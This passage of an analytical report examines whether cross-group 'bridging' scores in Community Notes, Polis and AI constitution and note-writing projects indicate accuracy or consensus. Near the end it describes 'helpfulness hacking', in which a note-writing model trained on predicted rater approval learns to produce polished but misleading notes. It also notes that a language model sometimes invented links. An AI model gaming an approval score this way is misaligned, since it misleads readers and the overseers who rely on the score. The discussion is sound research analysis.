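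Both comparisons suggest that accepted notes are better than the rest, but they don't show how much of the difference is due to bridging. In Wack and Warren's data, notes on false posts also had a larger share of helpful ratings, so a plain count would have pointed the same way. Researchers would have to compare the accuracy of notes with the same overall approval but different patterns of support, like notes C and D in the earlier example. Both had 80 percent approval, but only note D had it on each side. If notes like D were accurate more often than notes like C, the spread of support would be evidence of accuracy beyond overall approval. None of these studies makes that comparison. The December survey did compare bridging with a plain count, but it measured persuasion rather than accuracy.

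Most of this evidence also comes from English-language posts, and Community Notes seems to work differently in other languages. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the program across languages, found that 24 percent of notes in Serbian were rated helpful, compared with an average of 11 percent in languages with more than 1,000 notes. Greater accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The pool of raters, the subjects and how close the political camps are could all affect how many notes pass, and therefore how well passing indicates accuracy.

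### Professional fact-checkers as a yardstick

*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies comparing Community Notes with professional fact-checking. One, by Saeed and colleagues (2022), found substantial agreement between contributors and professionals about which posts were misleading. Another found that Community Notes and users' replies linking to fact-checks seldom covered the same post, but usually reached the same conclusion when they did.

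These results show that contributors are generally competent, but not that bridging selects the better notes, because the comparison is between contributors' and professionals' judgments rather than between accepted and rejected notes. The overlap may also make Community Notes look more accurate than it is, since a claim that attracts both volunteers and professionals is likely to be prominent and fairly easy to check.

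Fact-checkers' verdicts are also an imperfect measure of accuracy. Wack and Warren cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers rated the same 188 posts and agreed with each other only 59 percent of the time. Grok agreed with them almost as often. On posts like these, even a flawless note would often conflict with some fact-checker's verdict.

*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in 7 percent of English-language notes rated helpful and 1 percent of those rated unhelpful. Raters seem to favor notes that draw on professional work, which gives some support to the view that agreement between opposed groups is evidence of quality. But 93 percent of the helpful notes had no such link, so these links can explain only a small part of the helpful notes' accuracy.

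These links also complicate the comparisons with fact-checkers, because a note that summarizes a fact-check will naturally agree with it. Counting that agreement as confirmation would be like counting the Greens who follow one commentator as separate witnesses. The agreement shows that contributors can find and share professional work, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that a crowd could replace the professionals.

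Raters don't all trust fact-checkers. Notes that linked to them were more likely to be praised for good sources, but also more likely to draw complaints about missing or unreliable ones. Mohammadi and colleagues report a similar pattern in other studies. Citing a source multiplies a note's chance of being rated helpful by 2.33, but citing one that people see as politically biased lowers it, and notes in emotional language do worse than neutral ones. A bridging score therefore depends partly on whether a note looks fair, so a note citing a true report is less likely to pass if only a partisan outlet has published that report.

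Goyal and colleagues doubt that a direct test is possible. They write that there is no ground truth for note quality, and that anyone who labels notes as true or false will face criticism from one or both camps. They therefore evaluate scoring methods by internal consistency and practical performance. Their own method gives more weight to raters whose ratings fit the emerging quality estimates. It needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy, which here means how close an early estimate comes to the one that many more ratings would produce.

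That is a reasonable way to measure speed, but it can't reveal an error that raters share. If both camps believed the same forgery, a better method would reach the wrong answer sooner, and raters who saw through the forgery might lose influence. Goyal and colleagues are probably right that nobody can label every note without controversy, but a researcher could check a random sample of accepted and rejected notes. She could restrict the sample to claims with a clear factual answer and hide each note's status from the people who check it. The medical reviewers' work shows that experts can do the checking.

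### Other politically mixed groups

Research outside Community Notes gives some reason to expect politically mixed groups to judge accuracy well. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared laypeople's accuracy ratings of news headlines with those of professional fact-checkers. According to Wojcik and colleagues, the ratings of small, politically balanced groups predicted whether a majority of fact-checkers would call a headline true or false.

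This comes closer to testing accuracy than the Birdwatch surveys did, because people outside the crowd had also judged the headlines. Unlike bridging, however, the method averaged the ratings of a balanced panel and did not require the two sides to agree. The nearest equivalent on Community Notes is the intercept without its penalties. The panel members also rated headlines that researchers gave them, whereas Community Notes raters choose what to rate and often have strong feelings about it. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, contributors tend to rate notes by political opponents as unhelpful, and partisanship often predicts their judgments better than the content does.

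Other results are less encouraging. Wojcik and colleagues cite a study in which even highly informed crowds with algorithmic help did worse than professional fact-checkers, and another in which a large enough panel of informed laypeople did better than three expert journalists. These conflicting results suggest that political balance is not enough by itself, and that it also matters whether people look for evidence. Professionals seem to have an advantage because they are more likely to leave the page they are judging and check it against other sources.

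Shi and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, estimated Wikipedia editors' political leanings from whether they mostly edited liberal or conservative articles. Teams with a balance of strongly opposed editors produced better articles than teams whose members leaned the same way. The difference was clearest for political articles but also appeared for social issues and science. Polarized teams had longer debates on articles' discussion pages and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies.

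The finding supports the idea that opponents catch each other's mistakes, but it may depend on features that bridging lacks. Wikipedia editors argue, answer objections and rewrite the text until both sides can accept it, whereas Community Notes raters vote separately on a finished text. Wikipedia editors share rules about what counts as a good source, which partly meet Miller's condition that the people who agree share standards of evidence. The study also measured article quality, which includes more than accuracy, and did not randomly assign editors to teams.

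Mohammadi and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of people wrote more helpful notes than individuals did. Politically mixed pairs did particularly well on posts that leaned Republican. If opponents improve a note mainly by arguing over a draft, bridging captures only part of the benefit of disagreement, because opponents rate the note only after it is written.

### Manufactured agreement

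These findings all concern people who mostly rated notes honestly. Agreement across perspectives is weaker evidence of accuracy if some raters coordinate their votes to fake it. *Gaming Consensus*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this kind of manipulation on historical Community Notes data. It found that coordinated users could lift up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings.

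The figure describes what coordinated users could have done against the core of the algorithm, leaving aside X's separate protections against abuse and organized groups. It does not mean that they had published a tenth of bad notes. The researchers also developed defenses, which X's system now includes. Still, fewer than ten ratings is a small number, and the result weakens the claim that a faction must win over its opponents to publish a note.

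Coordinated users can also try to hide helpful notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* found people on the messaging service Telegram trying to push displayed notes back to "Needs More Ratings" status, which would hide them from the public. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. Such attacks don't make the remaining notes less accurate, but they could still mislead readers if one side's false posts lost their corrections more often than the other's.

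Laprevotte reports that Meta, which adopted X's algorithm for its own notes program, has concluded the system is too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to extend to more countries.

Because bridging scores can be manipulated, past accuracy rates are a limited guide to future ones. The vaccine notes in the JAMA study date from 2023, when Community Notes was smaller and still fairly new outside the United States. As more platforms rely on bridging scores, people with something to gain have more reason to learn how to manipulate them. Whether agreement indicates accuracy depends on who is rating and why, so a one-time audit can't settle the question. X or outside researchers would have to repeat the audit, preferably on notes about subjects that attract organized campaigns.

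Manufactured agreement is a problem on both the definitional and the evidential reading. On the definitional reading, votes cast to imitate a camp do not express what that camp thinks, so the result is not a consensus even if the note is accurate. On the evidential reading, an accurate note that coordinated raters pushed over the threshold is still a good note, but its score is no longer a reason to believe it.

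## What does a failure to reach agreement show?

A high bridging score can be good evidence that a note is accurate even when a low score is hardly any evidence that it isn't. In the earlier example, a Blue rater's approval raised the probability that a note flattering the Greens was accurate from 50 to 86 percent, and her refusal would lower it to 31 percent. Suppose the subject is more bitterly disputed, and Blues approve only 12 percent of accurate notes and 2 percent of inaccurate ones, instead of 60 and 10 percent. A Blue approval still raises the probability to 86 percent, because the ratio is still six to one. But a refusal lowers it only to 47 percent, because Blues refuse nearly all such notes, accurate or not.

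A note's absence is similarly limited as evidence that the note is inaccurate. Suppose 60 of every 100 proposed notes are accurate and X displays 10 of the 100. Even if all ten are accurate, so are 50 of the 90 hidden notes, or 56 percent. Learning that X hasn't displayed a note therefore lowers the probability that it is accurate by at most about four points.

Explicit rejection is more informative than no verdict, but it is rare. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analyzed the notes that X had released by March 2025. Of the notes that marked a post as misleading, 11.97 percent reached "Helpful" status, 2.81 percent reached "Not Helpful", and 85.22 percent got no verdict. Even a "Not Helpful" note isn't necessarily false, since many health notes with that status passed when Wu and colleagues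 checked their sources.

### How many accurate notes never appear?

Estimates of the share of notes that X displays run from about 8 to 12 percent, partly because researchers count different notes. *Community Notes*, a 2026 advisory opinion by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, cites 8.3 percent for the period up to January 2025. Andreou and Sirivianos get 10.85 percent after leaving out notes with fewer than five ratings. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X displayed 8.9 percent of human-written notes and 18.0 percent of AI-written ones between September 2025 and March 2026. The AI accounts may write better notes or choose easier subjects. Meta has reported about 6 percent for its own program.

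The rate is lower on divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes displayed | All notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

In the same data, 39 percent of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation appeared. Andreou and Sirivianos, who sorted notes by keyword, found that 27.2 percent of notes about scams appeared, compared with 9.0 percent for COVID-19 and vaccines, 6.7 percent for immigration and 6.3 percent for Israel and Gaza.

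These figures don't distinguish accurate notes from inaccurate ones, and notes on divisive subjects may well be less accurate on average. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2 percent of notes lean toward their author's own side, where chance would give 50 percent. But accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gap. For it to do so, immigration notes would have to be accurate only a quarter as often as scam notes, assuming X displays the same share of accurate notes on every subject and no inaccurate ones.

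Few researchers have tried to count the accurate notes that stay hidden. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74 percent of accurate notes about that year's US presidential election never appeared. The Oversight Board instead describes the 74 percent as a share of misleading *posts* for which someone had proposed an accurate note. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, which cover all subjects, X displayed no critical note on 72.5 percent of the posts that Grok judged false and for which someone had written one.

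The best available estimate is that about three quarters of misleading posts for which someone has written a good correction never show it. This is rough, because Grok makes mistakes and a note that criticizes a false post may itself contain errors. About a quarter of these posts do show a good correction, well above the 6.9 percent of US election notes that appeared. Accuracy may therefore help a note pass, although a post with several notes also has several chances to show one.

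de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, evidence that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue submitted to the Board, report that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events frequently went unpublished. They don't say how many. They also found that roughly half of displayed notes concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, based on a language model's classifications and a manual review of 50 notes. By contrast, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti classed 65.2 percent of the posts that attracted notes as political. The two teams drew the line around politics differently, but the contrast suggests that contributors put much of their effort into subjects where notes seldom appear.

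### Why accurate notes fail

Some notes fail because too few people rate them, as Laprevotte found for a third of the near misses in his reconstruction. This especially affects small languages. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displayed 7.76 percent of Greek notes, which had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.68 percent, close to the global rate. The 2025 study across languages, also titled *Community Notes*, found 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes each. In 42 of them, no note had reached "Helpful" status.

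Other notes get plenty of ratings but fail because one side objects. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* examined notes that X had displayed and later withdrew. Raters with similar leanings favored notes citing low-quality websites about as much as notes citing high-quality ones. Raters with dissimilar leanings tended to mark notes down, especially those citing high-quality websites. The effect was small, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if opponents mainly punished poor sourcing. Notes also kept more of their support when the researchers reran the scoring without the dissimilar raters, but this is weaker evidence because removing a note's critics will usually raise its score.

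Notes may also fail because the claim they address is hard to settle. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) compared the reasons raters gave with how difficult each claim seemed to check. On harder claims, raters were slightly more likely to complain that a note missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect, biased or badly sourced. A short note can often refute a fake giveaway completely, but answering a misleading claim about how immigration affects wages might take several paragraphs. A low score on a note about that kind of claim may reflect the difficulty of the subject more than any mistake by the writer.

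### Controversial topics in a social media feed

A feed ranks posts on every subject together, so differences between subjects affect it even more. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues explored this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics* (2024), using a dataset of 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple bridging score could raise the quality of the websites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

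The two results are compatible. Suppose a feed has room for two links. Two gardening articles score 0.8 and 0.7, a careful report on immigration scores 0.4, and a misleading one scores 0.1. The feed shows the gardening articles, so its average quality is high but the reader learns nothing about immigration.

Milli and colleagues suggest taking topic into account in the ranking if designers want to keep a range of topics represented. One way is to rank each link only against others on the same topic. The feed would then show both the better gardening article and the careful report on immigration.

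Separate standards could also help with notes. In the earlier examples, the false note about charity outscored the true one about the Greens, so no single cut-off could sort the notes correctly. A cut-off of 0.5 for notes that flatter one camp and 0.85 for notes that flatter both would sort them all correctly. But someone would have to decide which category each note belongs in, and writers would have a reason to dispute the decision.

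Ranking within topics fits the evidential reading well, since a score of 0.4 may be high for immigration and low for gardening. It fits the definitional reading less well, because most of one camp may still oppose the best-supported statement on immigration, in which case it isn't common ground even if it ranks first in its topic. Designers would also have to decide how much space to give each topic, which they can't work out from votes on individual links.

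### Does bridging reward vagueness?

If vague statements do rise to the top, as ICIP warns, statements that score low do so partly because they are clear. Blair and colleagues give a possible example from a Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage, in which 339 people voted on 54 comments. Each scoring method ranked a different comment first.

| Method | Top-ranked comment, in summary | Approval |
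|---|---|---|
| Pairwise disagreement | Something must be done about income inequality, and this is a good if imperfect start | 72% |
| p-mean (lower rate only) | No business should pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
| Polis's score | Customers will have to pay more, and may spend less and go out less | 59% |

The first comment is close to a platitude, although it does take a side by calling the policy a good start. The second sounds firm but doesn't specify how much a livable wage is. Polis's own formula selected the most concrete of the three, so the conversation doesn't show that every bridging score favors vague statements.

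Blair and colleagues propose giving platitudes less weight, with moderators or a language model identifying them. The weight applies only when a comment is used to divide voters for scoring other comments, so it would reduce a platitude's influence on those scores. But a platitude that everybody approved would still come first under pairwise disagreement, because every possible pair of voters would support it. To move it down, organizers would have to penalize its own score.

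*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (October 2026), which found no general advantage for ambiguous statements, measured ambiguity by what people think a statement implies. Raters consider concrete cases and judge whether the statement permits each one. If *p* is their average judgment on a case, from 0 (prohibits) to 1 (permits), the ambiguity for that case is 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*). This is 0 if everyone is sure of the same answer, 0.36 if nine in ten say the statement permits the case, and 1 if they split evenly. The statement's score is the average over all the cases.

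For the Polis statements, the researchers used language models to generate the cases and serve as raters. The statements came from the Taiwanese consultation on Uber and three Austrian discussions of climate policy, on energy, housing, and production and consumption. The researchers expected ambiguity to help statements win support from both opinion groups, but it didn't. They suggest this is because vague statements may not reassure either side about what would happen in practice.

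The result is fairly good evidence against the claim that vague statements generally do better, but the measure is imperfect. Its scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those from human raters in a test on 20 university speech policies, and the researchers didn't repeat that test on Polis statements. Even if vague statements don't generally do better, a platitude can sometimes come first, as in Seattle, and organizers often act only on the first few statements.

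The study also gives a reason to be cautious about asking a language model to spot platitudes. The researchers wrote 20 policies designed to sound clearer or vaguer than they were. When they simply asked a model to rate how ambiguous each one was, it ranked them in nearly the reverse of the intended order. They had built the test to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But a model could penalize a carefully qualified proposal and let a confident slogan through.

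### Minorities outside the main division

Bridging protects each camp from the other, but it does not protect a minority that both dislike, as in Ovadya and Thorburn's case of a shared prejudice. Suppose six of the town's 100 residents belong to a religious community, three of them Greens and three Blues. A false note accuses the community of cheating on its taxes. All six reject it, but 45 of the 60 Greens and 30 of the 40 Blues approve it, which is 75 percent of each camp. An accurate note corrects the rumor. All six approve it, but only 12 other Greens and 7 other Blues do, bringing its approval to 25 percent of each camp. The false note scores three times as high as the correction if the score is the lower of the two camps' approval rates, and nine times as high if the rates are multiplied.

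If the software treated the six as a third group, the false note's lowest approval rate would fall to zero. On Polis, its score would be about 0.08. But the software would be unlikely to detect this group if its members vote like other Greens and Blues on everything else. On Community Notes, the six raters would sit at different points on the viewpoint line, and their shared objection would look like scattered dissatisfaction.

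The Oversight Board considered this danger when Meta asked which countries it should leave out if it extended its notes program beyond the United States. The Board warned that prejudice against a minority could become the "bridge" between larger groups that otherwise disagree. A technical expert told it that even in a country with a prominent liberal-conservative divide, the algorithm could instead learn a division over support for a soccer star.

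A group of South Asian organizations gave the Board some evidence that notes on X favored majorities in India, where ethnicity, religion, language and caste overlap in politics. The Board thought the evidence was too limited to show how common the problem was, but plausible enough that Meta should first examine the social divisions in each country. Experts also told the Board that the algorithm could technically use several lines of disagreement at once.

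More dividing lines would help only if members of the minority rate notes and the ratings show what they have in common. They would also make agreement harder to reach, because a third group that can block a false accusation can also block an accurate note that embarrasses its leaders. Protecting more groups from harmful notes therefore means hiding more true ones, unless designers let some groups' objections count only on certain subjects.

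### Where the conditions for agreement are missing

Much of the Board's advice concerns countries where ratings would not reliably show what people think or what is true. The middle column below gives one way each problem could keep an accurate note from appearing.

| Problem | How an accurate note could fail | The Board's advice to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Repression and a weak civil society | Raters are afraid to support a note that criticizes the government | Leave the country out until tests show that contributors' privacy is secure |
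| Persistent obstacles to internet access | The people who know what happened can't rate the note | Leave the country out |
| Languages the program can't handle | Too few raters can read the note | Delay the launch |
| Large disinformation networks | Coordinated accounts vote the note down | Leave the country out at first |
| Divisions that don't fit a single line | Groups with a shared prejudice reject the note | Use extreme caution and test in more familiar settings first |

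The Board also advised against introducing notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. The evidence it received suggests that notes often come too late there, or not at all. During the 2024 riots after the Southport attack in the United Kingdom, five prominent accounts that spread false information shared 1,060 posts on X, one of which received a note. De la Fuente and colleagues sampled widely shared false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton and found that 10 percent got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. In an emergency, the absence of a note may mean only that contributors haven't had time.

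When several of these conditions are missing, high scores lose their value too. A note that repeats government propaganda could win approval from every rater who dares to take part. The Board asked Meta to give more weight to the harm that notes might cause than to the harm they might fail to prevent. Wojcik and colleagues made a similar choice when they set X's penalties. Both choices mean that more accurate notes stay hidden and fewer harmful ones are shown.

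### A mistake, or a correct result?

Suppose X doesn't display an accurate note about immigration because most raters on one side call it unhelpful. On the evidential reading, this is an error, because the note has the quality that the score is supposed to detect. On the definitional reading, the result is correct, because the two sides don't agree about the note, but the low score isn't evidence that the note is inaccurate.

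The definitional description applies only once enough people have rated the note. A note with six ratings hasn't yet failed to win agreement, because too few people have rated it. On both readings, then, the remedy for Laprevotte's near misses is to find more raters. The readings differ on what to do about a note that hundreds of people on each side have rated and one side has rejected. Someone who wants accurate notes might lower the cut-off for such cases or bring in a fact-checker, while someone who wants to report consensus would have no reason to change anything.

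Withholding correct notes seems a less serious error if, as Coleman argues in defense of the practice, they won't inform people who reject them. De la Fuente and colleagues add that more notes on controversial posts might erode the trust the program enjoys across the political spectrum, though they did not test this.

However, showing no note can mislead readers. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research by Pennycook and colleagues (2020), who found that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers used to seeing notes might likewise assume that a post without one is sound. That would usually be a bad inference. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that even among posts for which at least five users had requested a note, only 17.1 percent ended up displaying one. An ordinary reader who sees no note can't tell whether contributors found nothing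 wrong with the post, disagreed about it, or never looked at it.

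## Which reading do AI projects built on bridging adopt?

AI developers and researchers have used bridging scores for two main purposes. Some choose rules for chatbots by finding what people in opposed groups all approve of, and mostly treat the score as a measure of what the public wants. Others build AI systems that write Community Notes, and predict which notes opposed raters will find helpful. They treat the score as a sign that a note is good. Few projects say outright which reading they adopt, so the best clues are what their designers would count as an error and whom they would let correct it.

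### A constitution chosen by public vote

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to collect principles from the public and then trained a language model on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which builds on Constitutional AI. In that training method, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model uses the principles to pick the better of two responses, and training then makes similar responses more likely.

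The team recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, inviting only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it. Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They also reworded some, changing "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." They classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a new constitution would not give a model the means to report anything.

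Polis found two opinion groups, and the team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the groups' estimated approval rates. Like Polis's developers, Huang and colleagues say this score helps protect against the "tyranny of the majority". That argument is about fairness in whose votes affect the result, and it gives no reason to think the winning principles are correct.

The team also needed a cut-off score but saw no particular "true" reference point for one. The constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until these also contained 95 ideas. This put the cut-off at 0.723. With two groups, a statement scores about 0.72 if 85 percent of each group approves it, or if everybody in one group and 72 percent of the other do. The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements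 were included.

Matching the length of the two constitutions made the two models easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. But it would be an odd way to detect correct principles, because the number of correct principles does not depend on the length of Anthropic's list. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the votes alone define the consensus, because if Anthropic's document had contained 60 ideas, the public constitution would have been shorter with the same votes.

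After merging similar statements, the team turned them into 75 instructions for comparing responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Many responses can be respectful, but the instruction always favors the most respectful one. Another principle favors the response that is "least scary". When the team asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution declined, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution told one. Huang and colleagues cite this as an example of a model's behavior matching its constitution. The refusal may not match what participants meant, since someone can want a chatbot not to be frightening and still want it to tell ghost stories on request.

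*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, who must apply general language to unforeseen cases. Participants in this experiment voted on the original, general statements, but not on the reworded instructions or on examples of how a model would apply them. If agreement defines consensus, the final constitution therefore has a weaker claim to be a consensus than the original statements.

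### What the constitution was supposed to measure

Huang and colleagues define their goal as a model whose behavior is "consistent with a public's preferences for its behavior". They cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argued that AI developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than try to identify the true moral theory and program it into machines. He wanted the process for finding these principles to give no party an arbitrary advantage. The team presents its method as such a process because every participant could express views and vote on equal terms.

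The team also calls the public's preferences "latent", meaning that researchers can't observe them directly, so this is not the pure procedure it sounds like. They acknowledge that the choice of score, the merging of statements and the rewording could each misrepresent those preferences. The process could therefore run as planned and still give a wrong result. To find such errors, they suggest measuring the preferences in several ways and checking how much the result depends on their own choices. They do not say who, apart from the researchers, should correct an error. They treat the score as a fallible measure of what Americans want from a chatbot, not as evidence that a principle is right.

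They do evaluate the model by other standards. The two models differed only in their constitutions, and they performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public model and 72.4 for the other) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). Human raters found them about equally helpful, and a barely significant difference in harmlessness seems to favor Anthropic's constitution. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, particularly disability.

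Huang and colleagues present the lower bias as a benefit of public participation. The result is much weaker evidence for bridging, because they did not train a model on principles chosen by a simple majority, or on the statements that scored poorly. Compared with Anthropic's constitution, the public one also paid more attention to accessibility and more often described good behavior than bad. Either difference might explain the result. Two of the statements the team wrote to start the discussion were that AI should prioritize marginalized communities and that it should rectify historical injustices. The public constitution included neither, but the model was still less biased.

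The method also left some hard questions unanswered. One statement put the common good above individual rights, another put individual liberty above collective welfare, and both failed because the groups didn't agree on them. The constitution includes instructions to choose the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable", but these offer little guidance. The team left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

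### Agreement from the public, quality from experts

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence AI. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) found that nearly all the projects were variations on Polis. One, which used the Remesh platform, relied explicitly on bridging. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) wrote guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. Each set took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and involved at least 1,500 Americans.

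The process began with an online discussion among 250 to 300 people, who answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. Software estimated the missing votes and ranked the answers by a bridging score, which was an answer's lowest approval rate in any demographic group, such as an age group, religion or political party. OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the top answers into 30 to 40 policy clauses. Each clause got a score for how well the public's answers justified it. If an answer had a bridging score of 0.6 and supported a clause to a degree of 0.8, the clause scored 0.48. The facilitators then chose 7 to 15 clauses, using the scores as a guide but not a rule.

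Experts then revised the draft. The medical guidelines referred to "trusted sources" without defining them, and doctors suggested a ranking. The facilitators added a clause ranking medical societies' guidelines first and individual doctors' opinions last. A second public discussion led to further changes, and about 1,000 people then voted on the finished guidelines.

| Guidelines | Overall support | Lowest support in any demographic group |
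|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |

The final vote measured support but did not remove unpopular clauses. The doctors' ranking of sources stayed in the medical guidelines with 64 percent support, the second lowest of the 11 clauses. If cross-group approval had been the only test, the facilitators would have had a reason to drop it.

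Konya and colleagues kept it because they judge policies on two separate scales. *Representativeness* is how well a policy reflects the informed consensus of the public, and *quality* is how clear it is and how well it reflects expert knowledge. They expect the public to improve representativeness and experts to improve quality. A clause can therefore win agreement from every group and still be bad, and experts are the ones allowed to correct it. In this project, bridging is evidence of agreement rather than quality, and the team calls the lowest approval rate a "proxy for consensus".

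They are less sure what consensus is. They note that the lowest approval rate captures only a narrow notion of it, and propose an adjustable formula that ranges from the overall approval rate to the lowest group's rate. The cycle path in the imaginary town would score 0.74 if the formula were set to the overall rate and 0.50 if it were set to the lowest group's. They say the right setting may vary with the situation, so designers would have to decide what kind of consensus they want before they could estimate it.

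The experiment is good evidence that Americans of different parties and religions can accept the same guidelines for AI. It is weaker evidence that bridging was responsible, because the team did not compare the guidelines with ones written by experts alone or selected by a plain count of votes. The team also had no objective measure of quality. They asked GPT-4 to compare each clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it found no conflicts but judged most of the comparisons irrelevant.

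### A score to find common ground and a vote to confirm it

In their later project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues separated the search for common ground from the test of whether they had found it. They treated the participants as three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Each group first held its own discussion, partly to build trust. About 120 people then took part in a joint discussion.

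The team used two bridging scores to find promising statements. One was the lowest approval rate across groups. The other came from the Community Notes model and favored statements with a high intercept and a viewpoint factor near zero. A statement qualified if it scored well on either. The team worried that the lowest approval rate could rule out a statement that united Israelis and Palestinians if the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one small subgroup would dislike it.

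If either score had defined common ground, accepting statements that failed it would have made no sense. The lenient rule is sensible as a way of searching, because participants could still reject bad statements in the final vote, whereas a stricter rule could have removed good ones before participants saw them.

A language model then redrafted the promising statements, and language experts and representatives of each side reviewed the redrafts. The final vote counted only votes that participants cast themselves, not predicted ones. Konya and colleagues say that this vote could validate or invalidate each point of common ground. They thus treat the scores as fallible evidence of agreement and use the participants' own votes to settle whether it exists. Of the projects that set out to find agreement, this one comes closest to the definitional reading, though only in its last step.

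All five joint demands to world leaders won at least 90 percent approval in every group, and participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Among five messages to people in the region, those with broader approval did not always rank higher. Recognizing both peoples' right to self-determination had the broadest approval, at least 96 percent in every group, but participants ranked it fourth. They ranked demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion second, although it had the narrowest approval, at 84 percent in the least supportive group.

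Konya and colleagues warn that methods based only on agreement may favor "anodyne" statements, which are too general to serve as the basis for a peace agreement. They want future systems to also score how concrete a statement is. So even this team judges usefulness by more than agreement, and does not think the best-supported statement is always the best.

### When the score becomes a target

The note-writing projects use bridging differently, with software predicting agreement before anyone has voted. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tried to recover useful information from notes that had not won enough support to appear. For each post, a language model combined the existing notes into 100 candidate notes. A second model, trained on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings, predicted how individual raters would judge each candidate, based on the text of the post and the note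 and on each rater's viewpoint factor and leniency. The system used these predictions to simulate a jury of random raters, put the predicted ratings through the Community Notes formula, and chose the highest-scoring candidate.

When the team tested the simulated jury on past posts with several notes, it picked the note with the highest actual score 70 percent of the time, almost twice as often as chance. The team then showed 42 participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, the new notes alongside the best existing ones for 100 posts. Participants preferred the new note 75.2 percent of the time. In a smaller follow-up, participants preferred the jury's choice to a random candidate 61.5 percent of the time, so choosing by predicted score improved the result beyond what the language model's ability to write a clear summary achieved alone.

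The new notes had an average helpfulness score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing ones. Both averages are below the 0.40 that a note needs to appear on X, but each note had only about five ratings, and the formula's penalties keep scores low when a note has so few.

In addition to using the simulated jury, De and colleagues rejected candidates that were argumentative, contained speculation, or included invalid links or links that the original notes had not used. Eight percent of candidates failed the test for valid links, usually because the language model had cut a link short but occasionally because it had invented one. The jury could not open links, so it might have scored such a note highly. The extra rules are easier to justify if a high score is an imperfect sign of a good note than if the jury's approval is all that makes a note good. But the experiment measured only what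 participants thought of the notes, not whether the notes were accurate.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of them members of the Community Notes team, proposed training a model to write notes that score well. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. First, a reward model would learn from past ratings to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a new note. The Community Notes formula would then combine these predictions into an expected note intercept. Finally, training would adjust the writing model to produce notes with higher expected intercepts.

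This is the clearest use of bridging as evidence. A predicted rating is not a vote and can't make a note the consensus, so it is useful only as evidence. Li and colleagues want it to be evidence of quality. They expect the feedback to improve models' ability to write "accurate, unbiased, broadly helpful notes". They also recognize that a high score can be wrong, a problem they call "helpfulness hacking". A model that learns to maximize raters' approval may learn to write polished but misleading notes if approval does not perfectly track accuracy.

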